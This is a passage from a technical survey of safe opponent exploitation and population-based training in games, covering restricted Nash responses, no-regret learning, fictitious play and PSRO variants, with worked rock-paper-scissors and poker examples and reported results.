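The gain stays at twice the permitted loss until the agent stops playing scissors altogether, at which point it risks losing 1/3 to gain 2/3. After that, the possible loss grows faster than the gain, rising from 1/3 to 1 as the gain rises from 2/3 to 1.

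Peter McCracken and Michael Bowling, who studied this problem in 2004, call a policy ε-safe if its guaranteed minimum is at most ε below the value of the game. For a given ε, the best compromise is the ε-safe policy that earns the most against the model of the opponent, but Johanson and colleagues considered this policy infeasible to compute directly even in moderately sized games.

### Restricted Nash response and data-biased response

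Johanson and colleagues' alternative, the restricted Nash response, comes from solving a modified game. Before each hand, a hidden coin forces the opponent to follow the model σ̂ with probability p and leaves it free to play anything otherwise. The agent's equilibrium policy in this game maximises

p · u(π, σ̂) + (1 − p) · min over σ of u(π, σ)

With p = 0 this is a Nash policy, and with p = 1 it is a best response to the model. Safe equilibrium uses a similar mixture, but with a rational opponent in place of the model.

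For any p above 0, the solution is also an ε-safe best response, where ε is the solution's own exploitability. A policy that guaranteed at least as much and earned more against the model would have a higher total, which is impossible because the solution maximizes that total.

The reverse doesn't always hold. In rock-paper-scissors with a model that always plays rock, the solution is the equilibrium policy for p below 1/3, (1/3, 2/3, 0) for p between 1/3 and 2/3, and always paper for p above 2/3. The policy that risks 0.1 is a solution only at p = 1/3, where it ties with many others. A designer who wants a particular limit has to search for a suitable p and may be unable to match the limit exactly.

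The advantage is that ordinary equilibrium algorithms can solve the modified game. Johanson and colleagues did so in less than a day for a simplified hold'em with about 6.5 billion states. For the two opponents whose results they plot, sacrificing a little of the gain against the model could make a response much less exploitable.

The method works less well when the model comes from limited data, as Johanson and Bowling found in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (2009). They tried to exploit an overly aggressive poker program, using a model that defaulted to calling in situations where they had never observed the program.

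With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the response more exploitable and less profitable against the real program. Even with a million games, raising p to high values kept improving results against the model but worsened them against the program itself. A million games of the program against itself were useless, because the program never reached many of the situations that a new opponent could create. A million games against a simple player that never folds gave much better results.

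In their data-biased response, p varies between decision points according to how much confidence the data there justify. The imaginary opponent has to follow the model where the agent has seen plenty of the real opponent's play, and is mostly free to choose its own actions elsewhere.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

An agent permitted to lose 0.1 per round can lose 100 over a thousand rounds. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm conjectured in 2011 that an agent could not exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game, then disproved this in 2015. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes Ganzfried and Sandholm's solution, in which the agent risks only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes.

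Those mistakes are called gifts. An opponent's policy is a gift if it isn't a best response to some equilibrium policy of the agent, so that the agent can earn more than v without taking any risk. The agent keeps an account k of its gains, which starts at zero. In each round it plays the policy that earns the most against its model among those with exploitability of at most k. It then updates the account:

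new k = old k + u(π, b) − v

where π is the policy it played and b is the opponent's action. The payoff u(π, b) is an average over the agent's own random choices, so a lucky draw doesn't count as a gift. A single hand of poker reveals only part of the opponent's policy. The agent therefore credits itself with the least it could expect to earn against any policy that fits what it saw.

A policy with exploitability of at most k can't reduce the account by more than k, so the account never goes below zero. After T rounds, the agent's expected total is therefore at least Tv.

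In rock-paper-scissors, an agent playing the equilibrium policy never builds up gains to cover a possible loss, because every opponent action is a best response to that policy and so none is a gift. The agent therefore has to keep to equilibrium play, however predictable the opponent seems.

Exploitation becomes possible if the game also lets the opponent concede, which gives the agent 0.3. After one concession, k rises to 0.3. An agent that now expects rock can play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.333, 0.633 and 0.033. If the opponent plays rock, the agent earns 0.6 on average and k rises to 0.9, so next time it can play paper almost always. If the opponent plays scissors instead, the agent loses 0.3 on average, k returns to zero and the agent goes back to equilibrium play. One gift can therefore allow a great deal of exploitation, as long as the agent's model of the opponent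 remains correct.

McCracken and Bowling's earlier rule also works without gifts, because it adds a small allowance to the account each round. With an allowance of 1/t in round t, an agent in rock-paper-scissors can lose at most about 7.5 in total over a thousand rounds. The average loss per round approaches zero only as play continues indefinitely, which is why Jeary and Turrini don't count the rule as safe for a match of fixed length.

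### Checking the finished policy before use

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, return to a fixed budget per hand but check every policy before the agent plays it. Their method, published in July 2026, is called CS-RNR, for confidence-scheduled restricted responses. They tested it mainly on a six-card version of Leduc poker with an ante of one chip and a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. The agent starts with an equilibrium policy. At six points in an 800-hand match, it does the following:

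1. It groups similar situations and counts how often the opponent takes each action in each group, which gives 30 frequencies in all. For each one, it computes a confidence interval that remains valid however often the agent looks at the data (a confidence sequence). The chance that any of the 30 ever misses the true frequency is at most 5%, given some simplifying assumptions. The agent treats a frequency as a weakness only if the whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency.
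2. It builds a conservative model from the end of the interval nearest to equilibrium. If an equilibrium player raises 20% of the time and the interval for this opponent is 35% to 55%, the model raises 15 points more often than equilibrium. Wherever the agent has found no weakness, the model follows the equilibrium.
3. It solves a restricted game of the data-biased kind, in which the opponent follows the model with probability p at each decision point. The possible values of p run from 0 to 0.9, and the agent can move up by at most two steps at a time.
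4. It computes the exact best response to the finished policy in the original game. This shows how much the policy could lose, relative to v, against the worst opponent. If that is more than 0.15, the agent discards the policy and uses a lower p.

The fourth step doesn't use the model. A bad model can therefore make the policy unprofitable, but it can't make the expected loss exceed 0.15 per hand, apart from a small numerical error in v. This holds even against an opponent who knows the agent's policy and adapts to it.

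Li and Huang tested the method against 24 scripted opponents, 12 with one or two glaring mistakes and 12 with small errors spread throughout their play. The gains in the table are averages over the last fifth of each match.

| Method | Gain per hand over equilibrium | Highest exploitability of any policy used |
|---|---|---|
| Exact best response to the true opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Binary gate | 0.034 | no limit computed |
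| Half equilibrium, half best response to the model | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The binary gate tests a suspected weakness on a tenth of the hands and switches to a full best response once its winnings confirm the weakness. CS-RNR gained 6.2 times as much as the gate, but the gate is a weak baseline because it never finished confirming many of the weaknesses and kept running trials at a loss. The mixture gained slightly more than CS-RNR but exceeded the budget 13.6 times over. A best response to a nearly correct model can be extremely exploitable, and the mixture only halves that exploitability by playing the best response half the time.

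The fixed restricted response gained almost as much as CS-RNR and stayed within the budget, although nothing enforced this. On a smaller set of opponents, a fixed p of 0.7 reached an exploitability of 0.248. In this test, the main benefit of CS-RNR over a well-chosen p was therefore its guarantee of staying within the budget, as it added little profit.

Li and Huang also audited 36,000 hands in three small games against opponents that adapted to the agent, and found no loss above the computed limit, allowing for a small numerical tolerance. One of these opponents played badly until the agent began to exploit it, then switched to a best response. This tactic cost CS-RNR 0.009 chips per hand in Leduc, compared with 1.25 for the same system without a budget. Because the limit follows from the mathematics, the audit mostly tests the software.

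The agent often has too little data to find a weakness. Using a version of the test suited to longer matches, it had tried to exploit only one of the 12 opponents with scattered errors by hand 800, and seven by hand 5,000. In a larger form of Leduc, three opponents made mistakes worth about 1.3 chips per hand, but the situation in which they made them was so rare that the agent gained nothing from them in 800 hands.

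The guarantee also depends on a game small enough to solve exactly. The main version of Leduc has 288 distinct decision situations, and checking a policy against the whole game tree takes about three milliseconds. For larger games, Li and Huang propose approximate best responses. To preserve the guarantee, any errors in these would have to overestimate the possible loss, whereas estimates from trained opponents can underestimate it.

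### Guarantees from learning during play

An agent can also get a guarantee without a model of its opponent, from a no-regret learning rule that keeps running during play. Let R be the agent's average regret after T rounds, which is how much more per round the best single action would have earned against the same opponent moves. In a two-player zero-sum game,

average payoff ≥ v − R

This holds because, against any opponent policy, some action earns at least v. This includes the average of the opponent's policies over all the rounds, so the best fixed action earns at least v. The agent earns R less than the best fixed action, so it earns at least v − R.

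Hedge, a rule that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997, shows how small R can be. In each round it plays action a with probability proportional to exp(η·Uₐ), where Uₐ is the total payoff action a would have earned so far and η controls how quickly the agent reacts. To bound the regret when there are n actions and payoffs lie between −1 and 1, let W be the sum of exp(η·Uₐ) over all actions.

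- At the start, every total is zero, so W = n.
- In each round, ln W grows by at most η times the agent's expected payoff, plus η²/2.
- At the end, ln W is at least η times the total of the best action.

Combining these gives

total regret ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/2

For three actions and 1,000 rounds, the best choice is η ≈ 0.047. Each term is then about 23.4, so the total regret is at most about 47, or 0.05 per round.

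In rock-paper-scissors, the agent's expected payoff is at least −0.05 per round, whatever the opponent does. If the opponent always plays rock, the best fixed action, paper, earns 1 per round, so the agent averages at least 0.95. By accepting a possible total loss of 47, the agent can exploit an opponent who makes no gifts.

But the guarantee applies only to the average over all 1,000 rounds. After 50 rounds of rock, Hedge plays paper about 90% of the time. An opponent who then switches to scissors wins 0.82 on average in the next round, so the method offers little protection when a single round matters much more than the others. Hedge also requires the agent to know what every action would have earned. In poker, a player who folds usually doesn't show their cards, so the agent has to estimate those earnings and needs more rounds to learn.

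### Opponents who react to past play

Regret compares the agent's payoff with what another action would have earned against the same opponent moves. But the opponent might have moved differently if the agent had acted differently. The prisoner's dilemma shows how much this can matter. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0.

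Suppose the opponent cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. An agent that defects for 1,000 rounds earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 1,004. Given the opponent's actual moves, defecting was the best action in every round, so the agent's regret is zero, even though an agent that always cooperated would have earned 3,000.

Policy regret, a measure that Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed in 2012, takes the opponent's reactions into account:

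policy regret = max over a of Σₜ u(a, σₜ after a in every earlier round) − Σₜ u(πₜ, σₜ)

In the example, it is 3,000 − 1,004 = 1,996, or almost 2 per round. The guarantee of v − R still holds in zero-sum games when the opponent reacts, but low regret no longer means the agent earned nearly as much as it could have.

No learning rule can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Suppose the agent has two possible first moves, and the opponent's response gives it high payoffs for the rest of the match after one and low payoffs after the other. The agent can't know which move is better before it chooses, and it can't undo the choice afterwards. If the opponent remembers only the last few rounds, the agent can try each policy for longer than that and measure the payoff after the opponent has adjusted.

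Sequential games make this harder because the agent's moves also change the situation. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that sees the opponent's move can work out what each of its own actions would have earned. In driving, braking earlier would have led to positions that never occurred, and the agent has no record of what the other driver would have done in them. Poker avoids part of the problem because each hand starts afresh, whereas a vehicle that crashes has no later rounds in which to raise its average result.

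### When the exact value is unavailable

Ganzfried and Sandholm's safe exploitation needs an exact equilibrium policy, but only approximate ones are available in large games. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace v, the value of the game, with v′, the guaranteed minimum of whatever policy the agent starts with. Whenever the agent's payoff exceeds v′, it adds the excess to the amount it can risk on exploitation. By the same argument, its expected average payoff never falls below v′.

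They tested this in Kuhn poker with six cards instead of three, using both an accurate starting policy and a crude one computed for three cards. One opponent played at random. Another played at random for 100 hands and then switched to a best response for the next 900. The table gives the agent's average payoff per hand.

| Starting policy | v′ | Random opponent: without, with exploitation | Switching opponent: without, with exploitation |
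|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | −0.061 | 0.141, 0.270 | −0.041, −0.035 |
| Crude | −0.098 | 0.036, 0.481 | −0.085, −0.047 |

The crude policy gained more from exploitation and even overtook the accurate one against the random opponent. This is probably because its lower v′ lets the agent count more of its earnings as gifts and take larger risks. But "safe" then means only that the agent does no worse than a poor policy would against its worst opponent. In another test, where the starting policy ignored all but one of four bet sizes, v′ was −0.297, while the value of the game was −0.056. The agent also has to find the policy's worst opponent to calculate v′, which is impractical in the largest games.

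Outside zero-sum games, the agent's security level can take the place of v, but it may be a poor guide. If another player can always force a bad result, as in toy Hanabi, every policy has the same guaranteed minimum. Damer and Gini (2017) point out in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* that a limit on losses then rules out no policies, so the agent plays a best response to its prediction. With the restricted Nash response, putting more weight on the prediction can move the modified game to another equilibrium, in which the agent earns less even when the prediction is right.

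Damer and Gini's own method, Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety, distinguishes an opponent who acts in its own interest from one who wants to hurt the agent. The agent chooses the policy π that maximises

w · u(π, prediction) + (1 − w) · u(π, the opponent's best response to π)

subject to earning at least its security level minus r against every opponent action. The weight w reflects its confidence in the prediction, and r is the loss it may risk. The name comes from Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a policy and the other responds to it.

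A five-action version of rock-paper-scissors illustrates this. Each pair of actions also gives both players either a bonus of 0.5 or a penalty of 0.5. The agent predicts rock, and r is too large to matter. If w is below 0.6, the agent mixes two actions and earns 0.7 against both rock and a self-interested opponent. Above 0.6, it plays the single action that earns 1.5 against rock but −0.5 against a self-interested opponent. The threshold is 0.6 because switching to the single action gains 0.8 if the prediction is right and loses 1.2 if it is wrong, and 0.6 · 0.8 = 0.4 · 1.2.

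During play, the agent updates r with McCracken and Bowling's rule and estimates w from how well the prediction and self-interest each explain the opponent's moves. In 100-round matches, the agent took 10 to 20 rounds to recognise a self-interested opponent and then did well. It reacted slowly to an opponent that watched for 50 rounds before changing its play, because the agent's early success had made both r and w large.

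Sometimes the agent can't practise against the opponent and has only recordings of its past games. For this case, Wu, Tang and colleagues, in *Conservative Offline Policy Adaptation in Multi-Agent Games*, choose the policy with the best worst-case result against all opponents that behave as the real one did in the recorded situations but may do anything in others.

One example is a maze in which the first player to reach an exit wins its reward and the other player loses the same amount. The agent can take a short path to an exit worth 1 or longer paths to exits worth 16 and 256. In the recorded games, the agent always heads for 256 and the opponent heads for a distant exit worth 64. An agent trained against a copy of this opponent learns to head for the exit worth 16, which it would reach before the copy reaches 64. But the real opponent responds by taking a nearby exit worth 4, so the agent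 loses 4. The conservative agent takes the exit worth 1 instead.

In a second version, the recordings show the opponent going for the 64 even when the agent heads for the 16. The conservative agent now takes the 16, while an agent that ignores the recordings and prepares for the worst opponent still takes the 1.

In larger games, Wu and colleagues approximate this by training the agent against an imagined opponent, with a penalty if that opponent departs from the recordings. In a chase game where the agent controlled three pursuers, its average score was between 33.6 and 34.7, depending on the recordings. It averaged 29.7 when trained without recordings, and only 21.3 to 27.8 when trained against a copy of the recorded opponent. These scores are against the opponent in the recordings, so they don't measure how the agent would do if that opponent later changed its policy.

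## Training against a population of opponents

Learning an opponent's habits during play takes time, which an agent may not have if it meets that opponent only once. A designer can instead train the agent beforehand against many different opponents. The agent's guaranteed minimum performance then depends on which opponents the training included and whether the designer looked for ones it missed.

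### Why self-play can go in circles

Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by self-play and always trains to beat its latest version. If it starts with rock, it learns paper, then scissors, then rock again. The fourth version is the same as the first, and every version has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible. A developer who tracks only the win rate against the previous version would think the agent was constantly improving, because each version beats the one before it in every round.

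*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) describes how this affects common learning algorithms. Some can produce only deterministic policies, and in rock-paper-scissors every deterministic policy loses to some opponent. Policy gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities in small steps towards higher payoffs, can produce mixed policies, but in plain self-play these policies generally cycle, diverge or change chaotically.

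One remedy is to store old versions of the policy and keep training against them. A new version that can no longer beat rock then loses during training to a stored version that plays rock.

### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each new policy is a best response to the average of all earlier ones. If π̄ₖ is the average of the first k policies and BR(π̄ₖ) is a best response to it, the next average is

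π̄ₖ₊₁ = (k/(k + 1)) · π̄ₖ + (1/(k + 1)) · BR(π̄ₖ)

The table follows an agent that starts with rock and, when two responses are equally good, switches to the one it didn't just play.

| Policies so far | Rock, paper, scissors | Best response to the average | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | paper | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | paper | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 0 | paper or scissors | 1/3 |
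| 6 | 1, 2, 3 | scissors or rock | 1/6 |
| 9 | 4, 2, 3 | rock or paper | 1/9 |

The new responses still cycle, but each one changes the average less. Here the average's exploitability after n policies is exactly 1/n. The latest policy remains as exploitable as before, so the designer has to deploy the average. In a game with several moves, the agent plays the average by picking one stored policy at random before the game and following it to the end.

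Julia Robinson proved that the players' average strategies in fictitious play converge to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games if every best response is exact. They may not converge in other games, and Lloyd Shapley gave an example in 1964 in which fictitious play cycles forever.

Leslie and Collins's 2006 theorem allows approximate best responses if their errors shrink to zero. The weight of each new policy must also shrink to zero, but slowly enough that the weights add up to infinity. Equal averaging meets this condition because its weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which shrink to zero but have an infinite sum. But if a designer trains every response for the same limited time, the errors may not shrink.

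### Policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play gives every old policy the same weight, even one that no sensible opponent would use. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), choose the weights by solving a small game. The method repeats four steps:

1. Play each stored policy of one player against each stored policy of the other, and enter the average payoffs in a table.
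2. Treat the table as a game in which each player picks one stored policy, and compute a mixture for each player, usually a Nash equilibrium of this small game.
3. Train a new policy for each player as a best response to the other's mixture.
4. Add the new policies to the population and start again.

If the loop starts with rock, the first policy it adds is paper. In the game with only rock and paper, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so the next addition is scissors. With all three actions in the table, the equilibrium is to play each one a third of the time. No response earns more than 0 on average against it, so the loop ends.

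When neither player has a better response in the full game, the two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium by definition. In a finite game, the loop must reach this point if every best response is exact, because each earlier round adds a new deterministic policy and there are only finitely many. With learned responses, the loop may also stop because training failed to find an existing better response.

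Even with exact responses, PSRO can take far too long to reach equilibrium. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider any rule that computes the mixture only from the payoffs between policies already in the population. For any such rule and every N, they construct a zero-sum game with N deterministic policies in which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or has to add all N policies first. By contrast, if the equilibrium uses only S policies, a rule with access to the full game's payoffs would need at most S + 2 rounds.

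### Stopping early

In large games, designers stop PSRO long before it converges, and the mixture they have may be more exploitable than the one they started with. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three policies. The second beats the first by 1, the third beats the second by 2, and the first and third draw. A population containing only the first policy has an exploitability of 1. PSRO then adds the second and puts all the weight on it, which raises the exploitability to 2.

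Their alternative, Anytime PSRO, chooses the mixture that does best against its worst opponent, including opponents outside the table. In the example, it plays the first policy with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, which lowers the exploitability to 2/3. Adding policies cannot increase exploitability, because the old mixtures remain available. In large games, the method approximates the worst opponent by training one while it adjusts the mixture. This version has no such guarantee, but its exploitability tended not to rise in experiments.

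Zhang and colleagues define a population's "population exploitability" as the lowest exploitability that any mixture of its policies can achieve. In rock-paper-scissors, it is 1 for rock alone, 1/3 for rock and paper, and 0 for all three. Their method, Global PSRO, trains several candidate policies in each round, estimates what the population exploitability would be after adding each one, and keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate. It also keeps the opponent it trained to make that estimate.

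In 13-card Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes, Global PSRO had an estimated population exploitability of 0.046 after about 154 million steps of play, compared with 0.193 for ordinary PSRO and 0.191 for Anytime PSRO. In smaller games, much of the advantage disappeared when the researchers chose among the candidates at random. Exact values for Goofspiel would have taken too much computation, so the estimates rely on trained opponents, and the true exploitability could be higher. The estimates also apply only if the designer deploys the best mixture of the policies, since another mixture may be much easier to exploit.

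Filling in the payoff table also takes computation. If each player has k policies, adding one more to each side requires 2k + 1 new match-ups. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) find in *Simulation-Free PSRO* that simulating games takes up most of PSRO's running time. Their method avoids this simulation and keeps only a limited number of policies, and they report lower exploitability than similar existing methods. The limit can't be too low, however, because some equilibria need several policies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium mixes three deterministic policies, so keeping two is not enough.

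In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) searched for better rules for choosing the mixture. A language model repeatedly rewrote the code of a simple rule, and the search favoured versions with low exploitability on four training games. The researchers then simplified the result by hand. The rule found by the search and its simplified version both ranked in the top three on all 18 games tested. Computing best responses and exploitability exactly limited the study to games with fewer than 350,000 decision situations. Some of these games have three or four players, where low exploitability doesn't guarantee a minimum payoff.

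### What the population's minimum covers

An agent trained against a population may do well against every member and still have a poor guaranteed minimum payoff. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors agent has only two training opponents, one that always plays rock and one that always plays paper. If r, p and s are the agent's probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, it earns p − s against the rock player and s − r against the paper player.

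The policy (0, 2/3, 1/3) earns 1/3 against both:

- Against rock: 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3
- Against paper: 1/3 − 0 = 1/3

No policy can get a payoff above 1/3 against both rock and paper. With a weight of 1/3 on the payoff against rock and 2/3 on the payoff against paper, the weighted average is (p + s − 2r)/3, where r, p and s are the policy's probabilities of playing rock, paper and scissors. This average is at most 1/3 because p + s is at most 1, so at least one of the two payoffs is at most 1/3.

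The payoff against a mixture is an average of the payoffs against its parts, so an agent also earns, on average, at least its minimum payoff over a population against an opponent who picks a member of that population at random. Here the agent earns 1/3 against every mixture of rock and paper.

But an opponent who always plays scissors is not a mixture of rock and paper, and against this opponent the agent loses with paper and draws with scissors, for an average of −2/3. If the opponent plays scissors a fraction x of the time and otherwise mixes rock and paper, the agent earns 1/3 − x. The agent therefore still breaks even when x is 1/3, although it never met scissors in training.

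In games with several moves, an opponent can fall outside the population without using any new actions. Suppose each match lasts two rounds, and the training opponents play either rock twice or paper twice. The agent learns to answer a first-round rock with paper in the second round, and a first-round paper with scissors. It wins the second round against both opponents and every mixture of them. An opponent who plays paper and then rock beats it in that round every time. This opponent is not a mixture in the sense above, because a mixture uses the strategy of one member, drawn before the match, for both rounds.

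### Stopping the cycle without a population

Storing old policies isn't the only way to prevent cycling. A policy gradient method called magnetic mirror descent chooses its next policy π to maximise

expected payoff − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, πₜ)

where πₜ is the current policy and ρ is a fixed reference policy, often uniform play. The penalty weighted by α pulls the policy back towards ρ, much as Diplodocus's penalty kept it close to human play. The last term limits the size of each step. In rock-paper-scissors, the pull towards uniform play makes each swing smaller than the one before until the policy settles. In other games, it can also leave the final policy slightly away from equilibrium.

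Rudolph and colleagues suspected that ordinary policy gradient methods would also work with enough of this regularisation. They compared three such methods with four specialised algorithms, including PSRO and a neural-network version of fictitious play. They did 7,000 training runs on five two-player games, the largest with about 27 million decision situations, and computed exploitability exactly. None of the specialised algorithms did better than the policy gradient methods. PSRO was mostly far behind, while fictitious play came close in a few cases.

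The result means that low exploitability alone is weak evidence that an agent needed population training. It doesn't rule out better population methods, because Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original version of PSRO, trained every algorithm for 10 million steps, and used five games, four of which were fairly similar.

### Leagues with dedicated exploiters

The best-known population is the league DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Its main agents played against themselves and against stored versions of other league members. They faced an opponent more often if it tended to beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. When an exploiter found a weakness, a copy of it joined the league, so the main agents had to learn to defend against it.

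In the rock and paper example, an exploiter would add the missing scissors. In StarCraft, nobody can check whether the exploiters found every missing strategy. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of rated human players, but that ranking reflects average results against people on a public ladder, few of whom had studied the program.

An exploiter in a league differs from an adversary trained against a finished agent because the main agents can still train against it. Designers also train agents with populations of cooperative partners to teach them many conventions.

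### Choosing environments and opponents together

An opponent may be hard to beat only in some environments. A racing driver, for example, may be easy to pass on a straight but not on a narrow bend. MAESTRO, a method in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), therefore chooses opponents and environments together. It keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a store of environments in which the learning agent did badly against that opponent. Training then concentrates on the most useful pairs of opponent and environment.

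MAESTRO ranks the pairs by regret. In environment θ against co-player σ,

regret(π, θ, σ) = max over π′ of u(π′, θ, σ) − u(π, θ, σ)

which is how much more the best possible policy would have earned. Suppose opponent A gives a regret of 0.5 on each of two tracks, while opponent B gives 0 on the first and 0.9 on the second. A has the higher average, so a designer who chose the opponent and the track separately would pair A with the second track and miss the worst case. Samvelyan shows that the same thing happens in practice with 16 random environments.

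A minimax-regret policy makes the highest regret over all pairs as small as possible. If that regret is R, the policy earns within R of the best possible payoff in every pair. This differs from maximin play, as a choice between two policies shows:

| Policy | Against a champion | Against a beginner | Minimum payoff | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.9 |
| Ambitious | −0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.1 |

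Here the better of the two payoffs in each column is also the best that any policy can achieve. Maximin selects the cautious policy because it scores 0.1 higher against the champion, even though no policy can do well against that opponent. Minimax regret selects the ambitious policy. It keeps hopeless situations from dominating the choice, but a policy with low regret can still lose heavily.

The guarantee assumes that training reaches an equilibrium between the agent and the process that picks its opponents and environments, and that regret is computed exactly. In practice, the method has to estimate the best possible payoff, which regret depends on. The guarantee also covers only the co-players and environments under consideration, so a guarantee for rock and paper does not apply to scissors. It does extend to mixtures of the considered co-players in the same environment, because the best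 payoff against a mixture is never more than the average of the best payoffs against its members.

Samvelyan tested MAESTRO in a laser-tag game and a car-racing game, including on Formula 1 tracks it hadn't seen in training. Its opponents were agents trained with rival methods and specialists trained on the test environment. The main results are average returns and win rates. *COvolve* (2026) takes the joint approach further by having language models write both the policies and the environments, which it treats as the two players in a zero-sum game that PSRO can solve.

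### Continuous control

A driver chooses a steering angle from a continuous range that often contains several good options. For example, the driver may be able to pass a slower car on either side, but steering between those two paths causes a crash. Common learning algorithms tend to settle on one option, which an opponent can learn to block.

*DiffFP* (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2025) combines fictitious play with diffusion policies, which generate an action by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Such a policy can put high probability on both ways of passing. In each round, the policy trains against opponents drawn from the pool of earlier best responses.

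In racing trials with three to five additional cars that the agent hadn't trained against, DiffFP crashed in 4 of 20 trials, compared with 11 of 20 for another diffusion method, QSMFP. As the evader in a pursuit game, DiffFP escaped in 64 to 89 of 100 games, depending on the pursuers. It did less well as the pursuer, winning 25 of 100 games against an evader trained with a third method, SACFP, while QSMFP won 58.

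Karthikeyan and Pant also estimated exploitability by training a best response to each policy. Two simpler methods appeared to converge by this measure, but one produced cars that drove in loops and the other cars that left the track. This is probably because the estimate depends on the algorithm that trains the best response. If that algorithm can't train a good driver, the response it produces gains little against a bad driver, and the bad driver looks hard to exploit. The racing game is also general-sum, since both cars lose in a collision, so even a true equilibrium would not guarantee a minimum payoff.

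### Learning from recorded games

Fictitious play normally needs a simulator, because each new policy has to play against the average of the old ones. In *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) replace the simulator with recorded games, giving more weight to those in which the opponent moved as the desired opponent would.

For example, suppose the players in the recordings chose rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. An agent that copies them loses an average of 0.4 points per round to an opponent who always plays paper. An agent trained to beat those players always plays paper, so it loses every round to an opponent who always plays scissors. To simulate an opponent who plays each move equally often, the method multiplies the weight of each recorded game against rock by (1/3)/0.6, or about 0.56, and the weight of each game against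 paper or scissors by (1/3)/0.2, or about 1.67. It can run fictitious play by changing these weights at each iteration.

Reweighting can't add moves that are missing from the data. In another rock-paper-scissors example, a fourth action works just like rock but appears in the data only against scissors, so it seems to win every time. An ordinary learning algorithm therefore always chooses it, and would lose to an opponent who plays paper. Chen and colleagues use an algorithm that penalises actions with little data, which keeps exploitability low.

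Another experiment tested the method on a robot arm that defends three baskets against a person throwing a ball. The training data contained 200 throws, only 50 of them from sessions with experts. The table shows how often the robot won against 20 test throws at each basket.

| Method | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 | Worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying all recordings | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
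| Copying successful recordings | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Learning to beat the recorded throwers | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Offline fictitious self-play | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The third method has a decent average but defends the first basket poorly, so a thrower who noticed would aim there every time. The worst-case column also applies to throwers who mix the three targets, for the same reason as with rock and paper, but not to unusually fast throws. With only 20 throws per basket, the true rate behind the 0.75 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.89.

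### Does diversity make an agent robust?

Designers often reward a new policy for differing from those already in the population. This variety helps when it adds an opponent that exposes a new weakness. But two policies can differ in every action and still pose the same problem. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth action that worked exactly like rock. A policy that always plays rock and one that always plays the fourth action would never choose the same action, but paper would beat both, and training against only these two would not reveal that paper loses to scissors.

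Zhang and colleagues compared four rules for choosing the mixture in PSRO, with and without a reward for diversity. The table gives the estimated population exploitability in 13-card Goofspiel after about 154 million steps. Projected replicator dynamics and AlphaRank are rules based on evolutionary game theory.

| Rule for the mixture | Without diversity reward | With diversity reward |
|---|---|---|
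| Nash equilibrium | 0.193 | 0.211 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.366 | 0.309 |
| AlphaRank | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| Equal weights | 0.230 | 0.149 |

Diversity clearly helped with two of the rules, but the differences for Nash equilibrium and AlphaRank are within the variation between runs. After only 19 million steps, all four diversity versions were worse on average. Global PSRO's 0.046 is far lower than any of these figures, which suggests that choosing policies for their effect on exploitability matters more than choosing them for their novelty. Adding a diversity reward to Global PSRO helped most in Leduc poker, and the gains elsewhere were small or inconsistent.

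How far such results support a claim of robustness depends on the opponents behind each number:

| Work | Measure | Opponents covered |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Exact exploitability | All, in small games |
| Rudolph and colleagues | Exact exploitability | All, in five larger games |
| Zhang and colleagues | Population exploitability, estimated for Goofspiel | All where exact; trained opponents in Goofspiel |
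| Chen and colleagues | Exploitability in three games; robot's win rate | All in the three games; throws at three baskets for the robot |
| Karthikeyan and Pant | Estimated exploitability; wins and crashes | Trained best responses; chosen rivals |
| Samvelyan | Average returns and win rates | Rival agents and specialists |

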